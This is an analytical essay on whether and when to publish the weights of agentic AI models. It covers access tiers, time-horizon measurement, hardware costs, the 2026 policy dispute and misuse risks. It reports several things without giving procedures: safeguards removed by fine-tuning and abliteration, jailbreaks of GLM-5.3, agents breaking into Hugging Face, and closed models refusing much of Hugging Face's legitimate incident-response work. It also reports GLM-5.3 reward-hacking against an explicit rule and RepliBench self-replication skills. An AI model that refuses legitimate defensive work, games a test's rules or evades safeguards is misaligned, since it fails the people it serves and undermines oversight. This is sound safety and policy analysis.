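# Publishing the weights of autonomous AI models: whether, when and after what tests

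## What it means to publish the weights of an agent

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights, the file of numbers that determines how the model responds, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. People can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a chat website. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 can work as agents, which means that they can use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human help. The developer of such a model must decide whether to publish it, when, and after what tests. It cannot correct a mistake afterwards, because nobody can recall a published file.

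### Weights, fine-tuning and agents

A language model is a layered network of simple units, and its weights (also called parameters) are the strengths of the connections between them. During training, the developer feeds the network a vast amount of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network reproduces the patterns in the text. *The Rise of Open Weights*, a history of the field by the software consultancy Scott Logic, explains that running the trained model takes only the weights and the architecture, which is the plan of how the network fits together. Running a model also costs many orders of magnitude less than training it. Scott Logic gives an estimate of about $170 million for training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, and people who downloaded the model paid none of that.

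Fine-tuning is further training that starts from a model's finished weights and changes its behaviour. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests, and anyone else who has the weights can use it for their own purposes. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, the model would not answer questions about Tiananmen Square. The American search company Perplexity removed or reduced that censorship by fine-tuning the published weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that fine-tuning takes little data and computing power compared with the original training. Some methods need even less because they train a small set of added numbers and leave the original weights unchanged.

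A model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to a scaffold, which is ordinary software that supplies tools and runs a loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model outputs the name of a tool and what to do with it, such as a command to run on a computer. The scaffold runs the command, returns the result to the model as new text, and prompts it for the next step. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the budget runs out. Scaffolds are easy to get. According to the technology news site The Decoder, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai published in June 2026, works with ready-made ones such as Claude Code and OpenCode. So a company that publishes a capable model has, for practical purposes, published an agent, even if it releases no tools.

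### Degrees of access

A developer can choose among several arrangements between keeping a model in-house and releasing everything. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts them on a spectrum and draws the critical line where the weights can be downloaded.

| Degree of access | Who can do what | What the developer can see | What the developer can change or revoke |
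|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff run the model on company machines | All use, if the company keeps records | Everything |
| Vetted partners | Chosen organisations use it, usually under contract | Partners' requests and the outputs, within the contract | The model, its filters, each partner's access |
| Public interface | Anyone with an account can send requests | Requests, outputs and patterns across accounts | The model, its filters, any account |
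| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers submit examples; the developer does the training and keeps the altered weights | The training examples as well as later use | All of the above, and the altered copy |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware can run, alter and pass on the model | Download counts at most | Future versions only |
| Weights with data and code | Anyone can also study the training and try to repeat it | Download counts at most | Future versions only |

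At every level of access up to and including hosted fine-tuning, the weights stay on machines the developer controls. The developer can widen access one step at a time, a practice called staged release, and narrow it again if something goes wrong. In 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to vetted partners because of cybersecurity concerns. Hosted fine-tuning gives outsiders some freedom to adapt a model, but the developer can inspect the training examples first and can delete the fine-tuned model.

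Many people who use open-weight models pay a hosting company to run them instead of downloading them. Some of these hosts are large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks processes over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, twice what OpenAI's API (its interface for programmers) handled at the end of March. A host can log requests, filter them and ban customers, much as the developer of a closed model does. But the open model's developer doesn't have this control, and a banned customer can rent machines and run the model without a host.

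Publishing the training data and code along with the weights comes close to what programmers mean by open source, which is the freedom to use, study, modify and share. Most "open" models of 2026 fall short of this because their makers don't disclose the details of training. Scott Logic argues that nobody can study or easily modify a model without its training data. That seems too strong, since the same history describes how Perplexity modified R1.

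### Why nobody can take a release back

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to academics only. They leaked a week later, and hobbyists were soon running versions on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. Meta could not get the file back. A few months later it published the successor openly, and a deliberate release like that cannot be recalled either. The developer can delete the file from the site where it first appeared, but not from the machines of people who have already copied it. If the developer later publishes a corrected version, anyone who prefers the flawed one can keep using it.

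A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses control of its safeguards. On a closed model, filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the weights. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who has the file can fine-tune them away or use abliteration, a technique that locates the internal signal behind refusals and suppresses it. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), takes it as given that someone who hosts a model can get round its safeguards, however well it resists manipulation through prompts. CAISI's staff downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, put it on cloud servers and tested it without sending a single request to Z.ai. A criminal group could do the same, and Z.ai would have no way to distinguish it from CAISI.

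Many users want the developer to be unable to interfere, because the benefits of running a model themselves depend on it. Solaiman and colleagues list these benefits as privacy for sensitive data, freedom to adapt the model, and assurance that the same version will be available next year whatever its developer decides.

### How long a task a model can complete

The usual measure of autonomy comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent built on the model is expected to complete at a stated success rate. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on each task and checks the runs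 for cheating.

The next step is to fit a curve, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. If a task takes a person *t* minutes, the estimated chance that the agent succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b·ln t)))

where *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the agent's results. The chance is 50% where a − b·ln t equals zero, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). For 80% the same expression must equal ln 4, or about 1.39, which gives a shorter task. How much shorter depends on *b*, that is, on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It can fall slowly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. A horizon without its success rate is close to meaningless.

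The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

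The newest figures come from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relaying reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate. He adds that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

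The record for open-weight models is thinner. The last one in METR's log of measurements up to May 2026 is Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025; all later entries are closed models. A rough estimate of GLM-5.2's time horizon therefore has to come from comparison with other models. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, the same month METR published a horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5. This suggests that GLM-5.2's horizon is hours rather than days, though a time horizon can't strictly be inferred from a different set of tests. Open-weight models have improved since. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the best of them six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity in October.

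The trend in these numbers is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Long tasks are also scarce. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours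 were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates.

The more serious doubt concerns the kind of task. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. METR (2026) acknowledges, in a note on the measure's limits, that most human projects lasting months require people to work together. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from such benchmarks with data on the work that OpenAI and Google give their own models. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's; by Faisal's account, the internal horizons were about 16 and 9 minutes. These differences are a strong reason not to read "a working week" as a week of an employee's job. They are less reassuring about misuse, because an intruder usually knows at once whether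 a break-in has worked, and agents do best on tasks with such clear results.

### Who can run such a model

The main obstacle is memory, because the weights have to fit on the specialised chips (GPUs) that run the model. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Only about 40 billion parameters are active for any given token, which saves computation, but the rest must still be held in memory.

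Developers commonly publish each parameter as a 16-bit number, which users can round to 8 or 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, the weights of a slightly smaller model, with 744 billion parameters, take up 744 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 372 billion bytes, or 372 gigabytes. Solaiman and colleagues add about 20% for working memory. They report that one Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory and cost about $32,000 in early 2025.

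| Bits per parameter | Weights | With 20% added | H200 chips needed | Chips at early-2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,488 GB | 1,786 GB | 13 | $416,000 |
| 8 | 744 GB | 893 GB | 7 | $224,000 |
| 4 | 372 GB | 446 GB | 4 | $128,000 |

These are minimums. Long agent jobs need more memory because the model has to hold its working history. For Llama 3.1 405B, a full history of 128,000 tokens takes a further 123 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning of that model takes 3.25 terabytes, compared with 810 gigabytes to load it at 16 bits.

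Few users need to buy the chips, because they can rent them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits on cloud machines. The cost is the number of chips times the hourly price, which varies widely. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, four H200s would cost $12 an hour, or $288 for a full day. For occasional use, it is cheaper to pay a host by the token. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. The model writes about 43,000 tokens per task on one widely used set of tests, which costs 19 cents, plus the input. A model of this size is too large for a laptop, but a small company, a university group or an organised gang could easily afford to run it.

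### Who publishes strong open-weight models

Most of the companies that publish weights are Chinese. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored highest among open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 51 points. MiniMax's M3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro had 44 each, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had 43. GLM-5.2 was also the only open model near the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on one leaderboard for agents, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. By August Z.ai had GLM-5.3 and Moonshot had Kimi K3, both of which Cloutier and colleagues rate as capable of much of the coding and agent work that earned Anthropic its revenue. American companies publish weights too, including OpenAI, which released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

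Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone in any country use, alter, sell and pass on the model, provided they keep the copyright notice. Other publishers have set tighter terms. Meta's 2023 terms for Llama 2 required any company with 700 million or more monthly users to ask for a separate licence, which in practice meant Meta's largest rivals. Such a clause gives the publisher grounds to sue a company it can identify, but it doesn't stop an anonymous user who already has the file.

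## The arguments for publishing and for holding back

In July 2026 the American AI industry argued publicly over open-weight models. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese models. On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, launched an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), in his first post on X. The letter had 25 signatories that day, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, and the copy Microsoft hosts lists more than 200 organisations. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website.

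The two sides were closer than their quarrel suggested. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The signatories conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. Amodei disputed the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

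### The case for publishing

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent concentrated power, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), the policy writer Ben Brooks argues that if most work comes to require AI and all the capable models are behind paywalls, every business and public agency will depend on a few suppliers whose product it can neither inspect nor adapt. Brooks calls this digital feudalism, in which people "must rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), objects that Anthropic widens the imbalance of power by using its own top model for frontier research and saying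 it will sabotage others who try to do the same. He wants such research opened to as many people as possible.

Customers do depend on the companies that host their models. In the summer of 2026, US export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). A customer with downloaded weights would have kept working. But publishing a model's weights lets more people use it without giving them the ability to train the next one. Brooks admits that perhaps only a few rich firms will be able to build frontier models, and that they may share them only for a time. Meta, long a champion of open release, was already suggesting in 2025 that it might keep its most advanced future models closed. Open weights therefore protect people much better from a supplier's decisions than from a company that holds a stronger model.

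A more modest argument for publishing, and one that is easier to defend, is that it lets people run a model privately on their own machines. When it published gpt-oss, OpenAI pointed out in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) that some governments and institutions can't let their data leave the country or pass through an outside cloud service. Brooks distinguishes a supplier's promise of confidentiality from the technical fact that the data never reaches the supplier. People who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company get only the promise. Those who run it themselves keep their data private whatever they use the model for. A speaker in a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, cited the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who make sexual images of children prefer open models because offline use leaves almost no chance of detection.

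Some research also needs the weights, because a chat window doesn't let researchers trace how a model reaches its answers or test whether its safeguards survive retraining. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026) that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". By August 2025, developers had shared 160,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, figures Brooks uses to measure the scale of experimentation.

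The letter's signatories go further and compare models to open-source software, which is secure partly because many people look for its flaws and fix them. The comparison does not extend to installing the fixes. Software users have good reason to install a fix because the flaw usually endangers them, but a user who wants a model's help with attacking others will keep the old file. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) supports both sides. It notes that open weights allow more research and testing, but that research on safety tools for such models is scarce, and it lists 16 unsolved technical problems.

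The signatories want organisations to save the most expensive models for the hardest problems and run cheaper ones for the rest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in August 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 points on Artificial Analysis' index at $0.68 per task, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. Openness doesn't explain all of the price difference, since the closed Grok 4.6 scored 61 at $0.84, the same price as the open-weight Kimi K3. Some critics fear that free models will destroy the investment needed to develop frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) answers that free substitutes are little threat while customers still pay for the best models, and that if customers switch, the best models weren't worth the premium.

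The argument from competition with China persuades many people in Washington who care little about the other reasons to publish. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the US should make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it doesn't cede the field to China. Huang also wants America to develop more open models. In 2025, OpenAI described such models as a form of soft power, because countries that build on American models tie themselves to American technology and norms.

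However, an American company that publishes a model also gives it to rival governments. And to win users from GLM or Kimi, it only needs to publish a model about as capable as they are, so competition alone doesn't justify releasing anything much more dangerous. OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, including GPT-5, which came out two days later. Amodei, though, worries most that an authoritarian government might build the strongest model and never publish it. To address that danger, Amodei proposes controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which companies train one model on another's outputs.

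Lastly, the signatories say that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to find and fix the same weaknesses. Closed laboratories offer their strongest security models only to organisations they have vetted. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, says this is already hurting the maintainers of open-source software, who miss bugs they could otherwise find. The best evidence for this argument comes from an incident in July 2026.

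### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that a system of autonomous agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. It had discovered the break-in earlier that week, and the agents later proved to be OpenAI's. The staff had a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions and needed to reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

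They first sent the material to leading closed models through the ordinary commercial interfaces. The analysis involved submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face didn't name the models at the time. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face's later technical report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

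The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, it used a version compressed to a 4-bit format, which needs only a handful of high-end chips. Hugging Face says that AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. The attacker's data and the credentials in it stayed on the company's systems.

The case shows that safeguards on closed models can block legitimate defenders when they most need help, and that running a capable model on their own machines avoids the problem. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports a similar experience within the newsletter's own team. The case also complicates the talk of national rivalry because, as Sherman (2026) observes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, a Chinese model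 helped an American company recover from an attack by American models.

One investigation doesn't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall, because we can't tell from it how many intruders use the same model. GLM-5.2 also didn't stop the attack. According to noze's account of the technical report, the monitoring system failed to raise the priority of its alerts, so nobody saw the full extent of the attack while the agents were active.

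The obstacle was also an access rule, which a provider can change without publishing any weights. OpenAI already invites security teams to apply for a model cleared for incident response. But a company has to get approval in advance, and it still has to send its evidence to an outsider. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure, but added that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". That restraint deserves some weight because the company's business is open models.

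### The case for holding back

The case for holding back starts from the fact that a developer can't undo a release. If it waits a month too long, it can still publish, and the public loses a month of benefits. This difference matters most when tests are poor, because people may discover a dangerous ability only after thousands of them have the weights. Brooks accepts this but replies that many others besides the developer can prevent harm after a release. Software companies can fix vulnerabilities, banks can block transactions, and firms that make DNA to order can control who gets it. Waiting can also do lasting damage if businesses come to depend on a closed supplier in the meantime, or if software maintainers miss flaws that criminals later find.

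The second concern is that people can remove a model's safeguards. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel give the example of gpt-oss. OpenAI delayed the model in July 2025, retrained it under controlled conditions to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that it was no more dangerous than models already available. After the release, people posted hundreds of versions with the refusals removed. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Petropoulos and colleagues object that each developer decides alone, by its own standard, whether to publish.

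The number of altered copies is weak evidence of harm, though. Someone may have the same reason Hugging Face had for wanting a model that doesn't refuse, and OpenAI had already assumed in its test that users would remove the safeguards. The count does show that a developer deciding whether to publish can't rely on refusals and has to consider what the model can do without them.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the argument that open weights help attackers in *The Defender's Window*, published on 17 August 2026. Earlier in the year, Brockman writes, OpenAI had begun to release its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, to give them an advantage over attackers. Since then, several companies had published open-weight models a few months behind the frontier. Brockman writes that the next, due at the end of August, "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape".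 Brockman doesn't name that model but links to the launch page of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The post doesn't ask Z.ai to withhold anything, though some readers took it as a case against open weights. Brockman advises defenders to start using AI on their own systems at once, and thinks AI may eventually help defenders more than attackers because it can write more secure code and prove that code correct.

In mid-2026 Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, judged that open-weight models were speeding up the work of expert attackers but couldn't run a whole campaign on request. In July, American and British government testers tested Kimi K3 on 41 exploit tasks, and it never achieved the most severe outcome, which was running code of its choice on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks. Such findings go out of date quickly, however,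 and a month later GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same benchmark in Z.ai's own testing, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

Amodei's strongest example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. The blogger Scott Alexander is less alarmed. He argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten) that most bioterrorists are incompetent and that AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would come first and governments would react.

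Alexander concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack might never come. Waiting for one has another problem, because a government can forbid new releases after an attack but can't collect the models that people already have. Waiting is easier to defend for hacking, where a published model becomes less useful as defenders fix the flaws it can find.

### Whether closed laboratories are the greater danger

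Other critics think the dispute is a distraction. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) considers the greatest danger to be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which build better ones again, until nobody can contain the result. This takes the strongest models and enormous computing power. Present open-weight models are too weak, and companies outside the frontier lack the computing power. The leading laboratories have both, and their internal models are far ahead, by a margin that is probably growing. So danielms proposes stopping frontier development, which doesn't require a ban on open weights.

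This is a good reason for a government worried about loss of control to look first at what laboratories run internally. It is a weaker argument about misuse, because a criminal needs only a model good enough for the job, not the best one. Open-weight models have also trailed the frontier by months, so developers will later have to decide whether to publish models with roughly the abilities that danielms fears inside laboratories today. If governments did halt frontier development, open models could still catch up to the point where it stopped.

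### What each side stands to gain

Nvidia sells the chips these models run on, and free models make the chips more useful. Truth on the Market calls this the familiar strategy of making a complement cheap to increase demand for the product you sell. Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, and Fireworks, another signatory, makes money by hosting models that other companies paid to train. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. Chinese developers win foreign users by publishing their weights, which some American officials regard as subsidised dumping.

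Anthropic sells access to closed models. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, and it is preparing to list its shares. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that greater scrutiny of open weights could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies. OpenAI has interests on both sides because it sells closed models and publishes some open ones. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. Masnick (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI then signed the letter, after its absence had become the focus of coverage.

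Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate. That is fair, but self-interested claims can still be true, and statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. One example is the signatories' admission about irreversibility. Another is Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese models, even though the ban would have protected Anthropic from cheap competitors. His position goes against Anthropic's interest less than it seems, because his praise covers only models without dangerous capabilities, and Alexander says the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Masnick complains that Anthropic opposes a ban on open models while seeking to ban everything that makes them good.

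### Disagreements about facts and about values

Several of these disputes are about how the world works, and better measurement could settle them or at least narrow them.

| Question of fact | Where people stand | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does wide access help defenders more than attackers? | The letter's signatories say yes; Amodei thinks the opposite at least as likely | The time and cost of exploiting a flaw and of fixing it, using the same model, measured separately for software and biology |
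| How much do filters on closed models hinder defenders? | Hugging Face found them a serious obstacle in one case | Refusal rates on real incident logs, with and without vetted access |
| How much can an attacker do with a published model? | Brockman expects a sharp increase in threats; the Kimi K3 test pointed to a smaller one | Tests with safeguards removed, then records of actual attacks |
| How far ahead are the laboratories' internal models? | danielms says far ahead, and probably pulling away | Outside evaluators testing internal and open models on the same tasks |

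Even perfect data would not settle other disagreements. Brooks and Alexander put a high value on people owning the tools they depend on, even if the supplier behaves well. Other people would give up that independence for a small reduction in the chance of a pandemic. Alexander is willing to accept hacks that cost billions of dollars before governments act, and admits that this sounds callous. Most of the people who would bear those losses have no say in the decision.

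The sharpest difference in values is over what to do when the evidence is unclear. Brooks and Amodei both accept testing before release. Brooks would let governments require outside evaluations and a documented decision, but would permit publication by default and restrict it only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and in June 2026 he called for the government to have the power to block dangerous ones, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If a model's tests neither establish nor rule out a serious danger, Brooks's rule would let the developer publish, while Amodei's could let a regulator delay publication.

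## What autonomy adds to the risk

To act on a dangerous answer from a chatbot, a person still has to understand it, find the right tools and notice when something goes wrong. An agent does much of this work itself, so a developer deciding whether to publish its weights has to assess what the model can do as well as what it knows.

### Misuse and loss of control

An agent can cause harm through misuse, when a person directs it to, or through loss of control, when it does something harmful that nobody asked for. These risks require different protections. Training a model to follow its user's instructions faithfully makes loss of control less likely, but it does nothing to prevent misuse by a criminal.

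*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. That definition suits closed models better, because a developer that has published the weights has already given up steering the copies. For an open-weight model, a better question is whether the person running a copy can still predict what it will do and switch it off.

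Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They mean that the evidence points towards the danger but has serious weaknesses, and they warn against reading the phrase as "unlikely". None of the studies gave strong reason to think its results would hold outside the laboratory. The two available studies on whether models can copy themselves unaided had conflicting results, but newer experiments have changed the evidence on that question.

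Misuse can also lead to loss of control. Someone could release a self-spreading agent on purpose and then be unable to stop it.

### What changes when the model acts

An agent lowers the skill its user needs. Expert intruders have always been able to tailor an attack to one company, but this takes them a lot of time, so they have saved it for valuable targets. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread with little human effort but can exploit only the flaws their authors programmed them to use. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue that agents remove this trade-off between tailoring an attack and spreading it widely, because they can do the tailoring themselves.

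Some security firms think this has started. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a consultant at GuidePoint Security describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's refusals. The founder of Armadin, another security firm, told Axios that the model can help intruders adapt their attack once inside a network. But forum talk is weak evidence, and a novice still has to set up the scaffold, choose a target and recognise when the agent wrongly reports success.

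Someone who has the weights can also run many copies at once. If an agent succeeds in one attempt out of ten and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* copies succeeds is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 65% for ten copies and almost 100% for a hundred. Real attempts are not fully independent, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, and a hundred failures may alert the target. But copies can also share what they find, which the formula leaves out. The provider of a closed model can limit how many requests each account makes, whereas someone running a downloaded model is limited only by the number of chips they have.

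Long unsupervised runs create different risks with criminal and honest users. A criminal who has to guide every step can manage only a few attacks at a time, but an agent that works without supervision removes that limit. An honest user's agent can break a rule early in a run and build hours of further work on that violation before anybody looks.

These three changes apply to closed agents too, but once an agent's weights are published, no provider can observe it or stop it. The safeguards trained into the model may also be weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used simple methods to get past the safeguards Z.ai had trained into GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

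Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Closed models' safeguards can also be broken. By the end of 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But doing so had become harder. For biological misuse, the time an expert needed rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A provider that monitors its users may well notice someone who spends seven hours attacking its filters, whereas a person who has downloaded the model can take as long as they like.

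### Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3

In October 2026 the security firm Irregular published one of the fullest tests so far of an open-weight model on long cyberattacks, using the publicly downloadable version of GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios, drawn from real incidents and set in simulated networks. In each, the model had to choose a route, complete a series of interdependent steps, and recover when an approach failed.

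GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had completed none. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes a model that had the technical skill for individual steps and often got through the early ones, but couldn't sustain its progress to the end. Closed models of similar overall ability, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better on the same scenarios. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 only about two months after GLM-5.2.

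The strongest closed models remain well ahead. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, although the tests were not identical. The gap looked much smaller when Anthropic tested a narrower skill, turning a software flaw into a working attack. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 did this in 12% of attempts and Anthropic's Mythos in 14%. Open-weight models may have nearly caught up on single steps and lag mainly on long chains, but part of the difference may only reflect how good Astra is, because the two comparisons involve different closed models.

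"At least once" is also a generous standard. A single success shows that the model has the capability, which is what matters to an attacker who can keep trying, but reveals little about how reliable the model is. A simulated network also differs from a real company's, and three successes are too few to show which kinds of target are most exposed.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 broke a rule it had been given, which bears on loss of control. In separate tests, researchers asked the model to find flaws they had planted in open-source code. Code memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. The rules initially allowed this, though it makes the model look better at finding unfamiliar flaws than it is. When the researchers explicitly forbade the model to output memorized code, it repeatedly output such code anyway and used it to reach correct answers.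 Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting the result a test rewards while breaking its rules.

A milder reading is that a model may just be bad at holding back text it has memorised. The practical problem for the person running the agent is much the same, because the model didn't follow a clear instruction. Irregular advises organisations to test how well a model observes restrictions before giving it more access, and to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as its answers.

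### Copying themselves and obtaining resources

Researchers worry about agents that can copy themselves because shutting down one copy doesn't stop the others. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from AISI, splits this ability into four parts: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, starting a copy on it, and keeping that copy running. Its tasks include buying time on a cloud service and passing the identity checks that financial companies require.

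The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. AISI found that models were good at obtaining money and computing power but weaker at the later stages of replicating themselves. It thought them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. RepliBench tests each skill separately and in simplified form, so a high score doesn't show that a model could replicate itself in those conditions.

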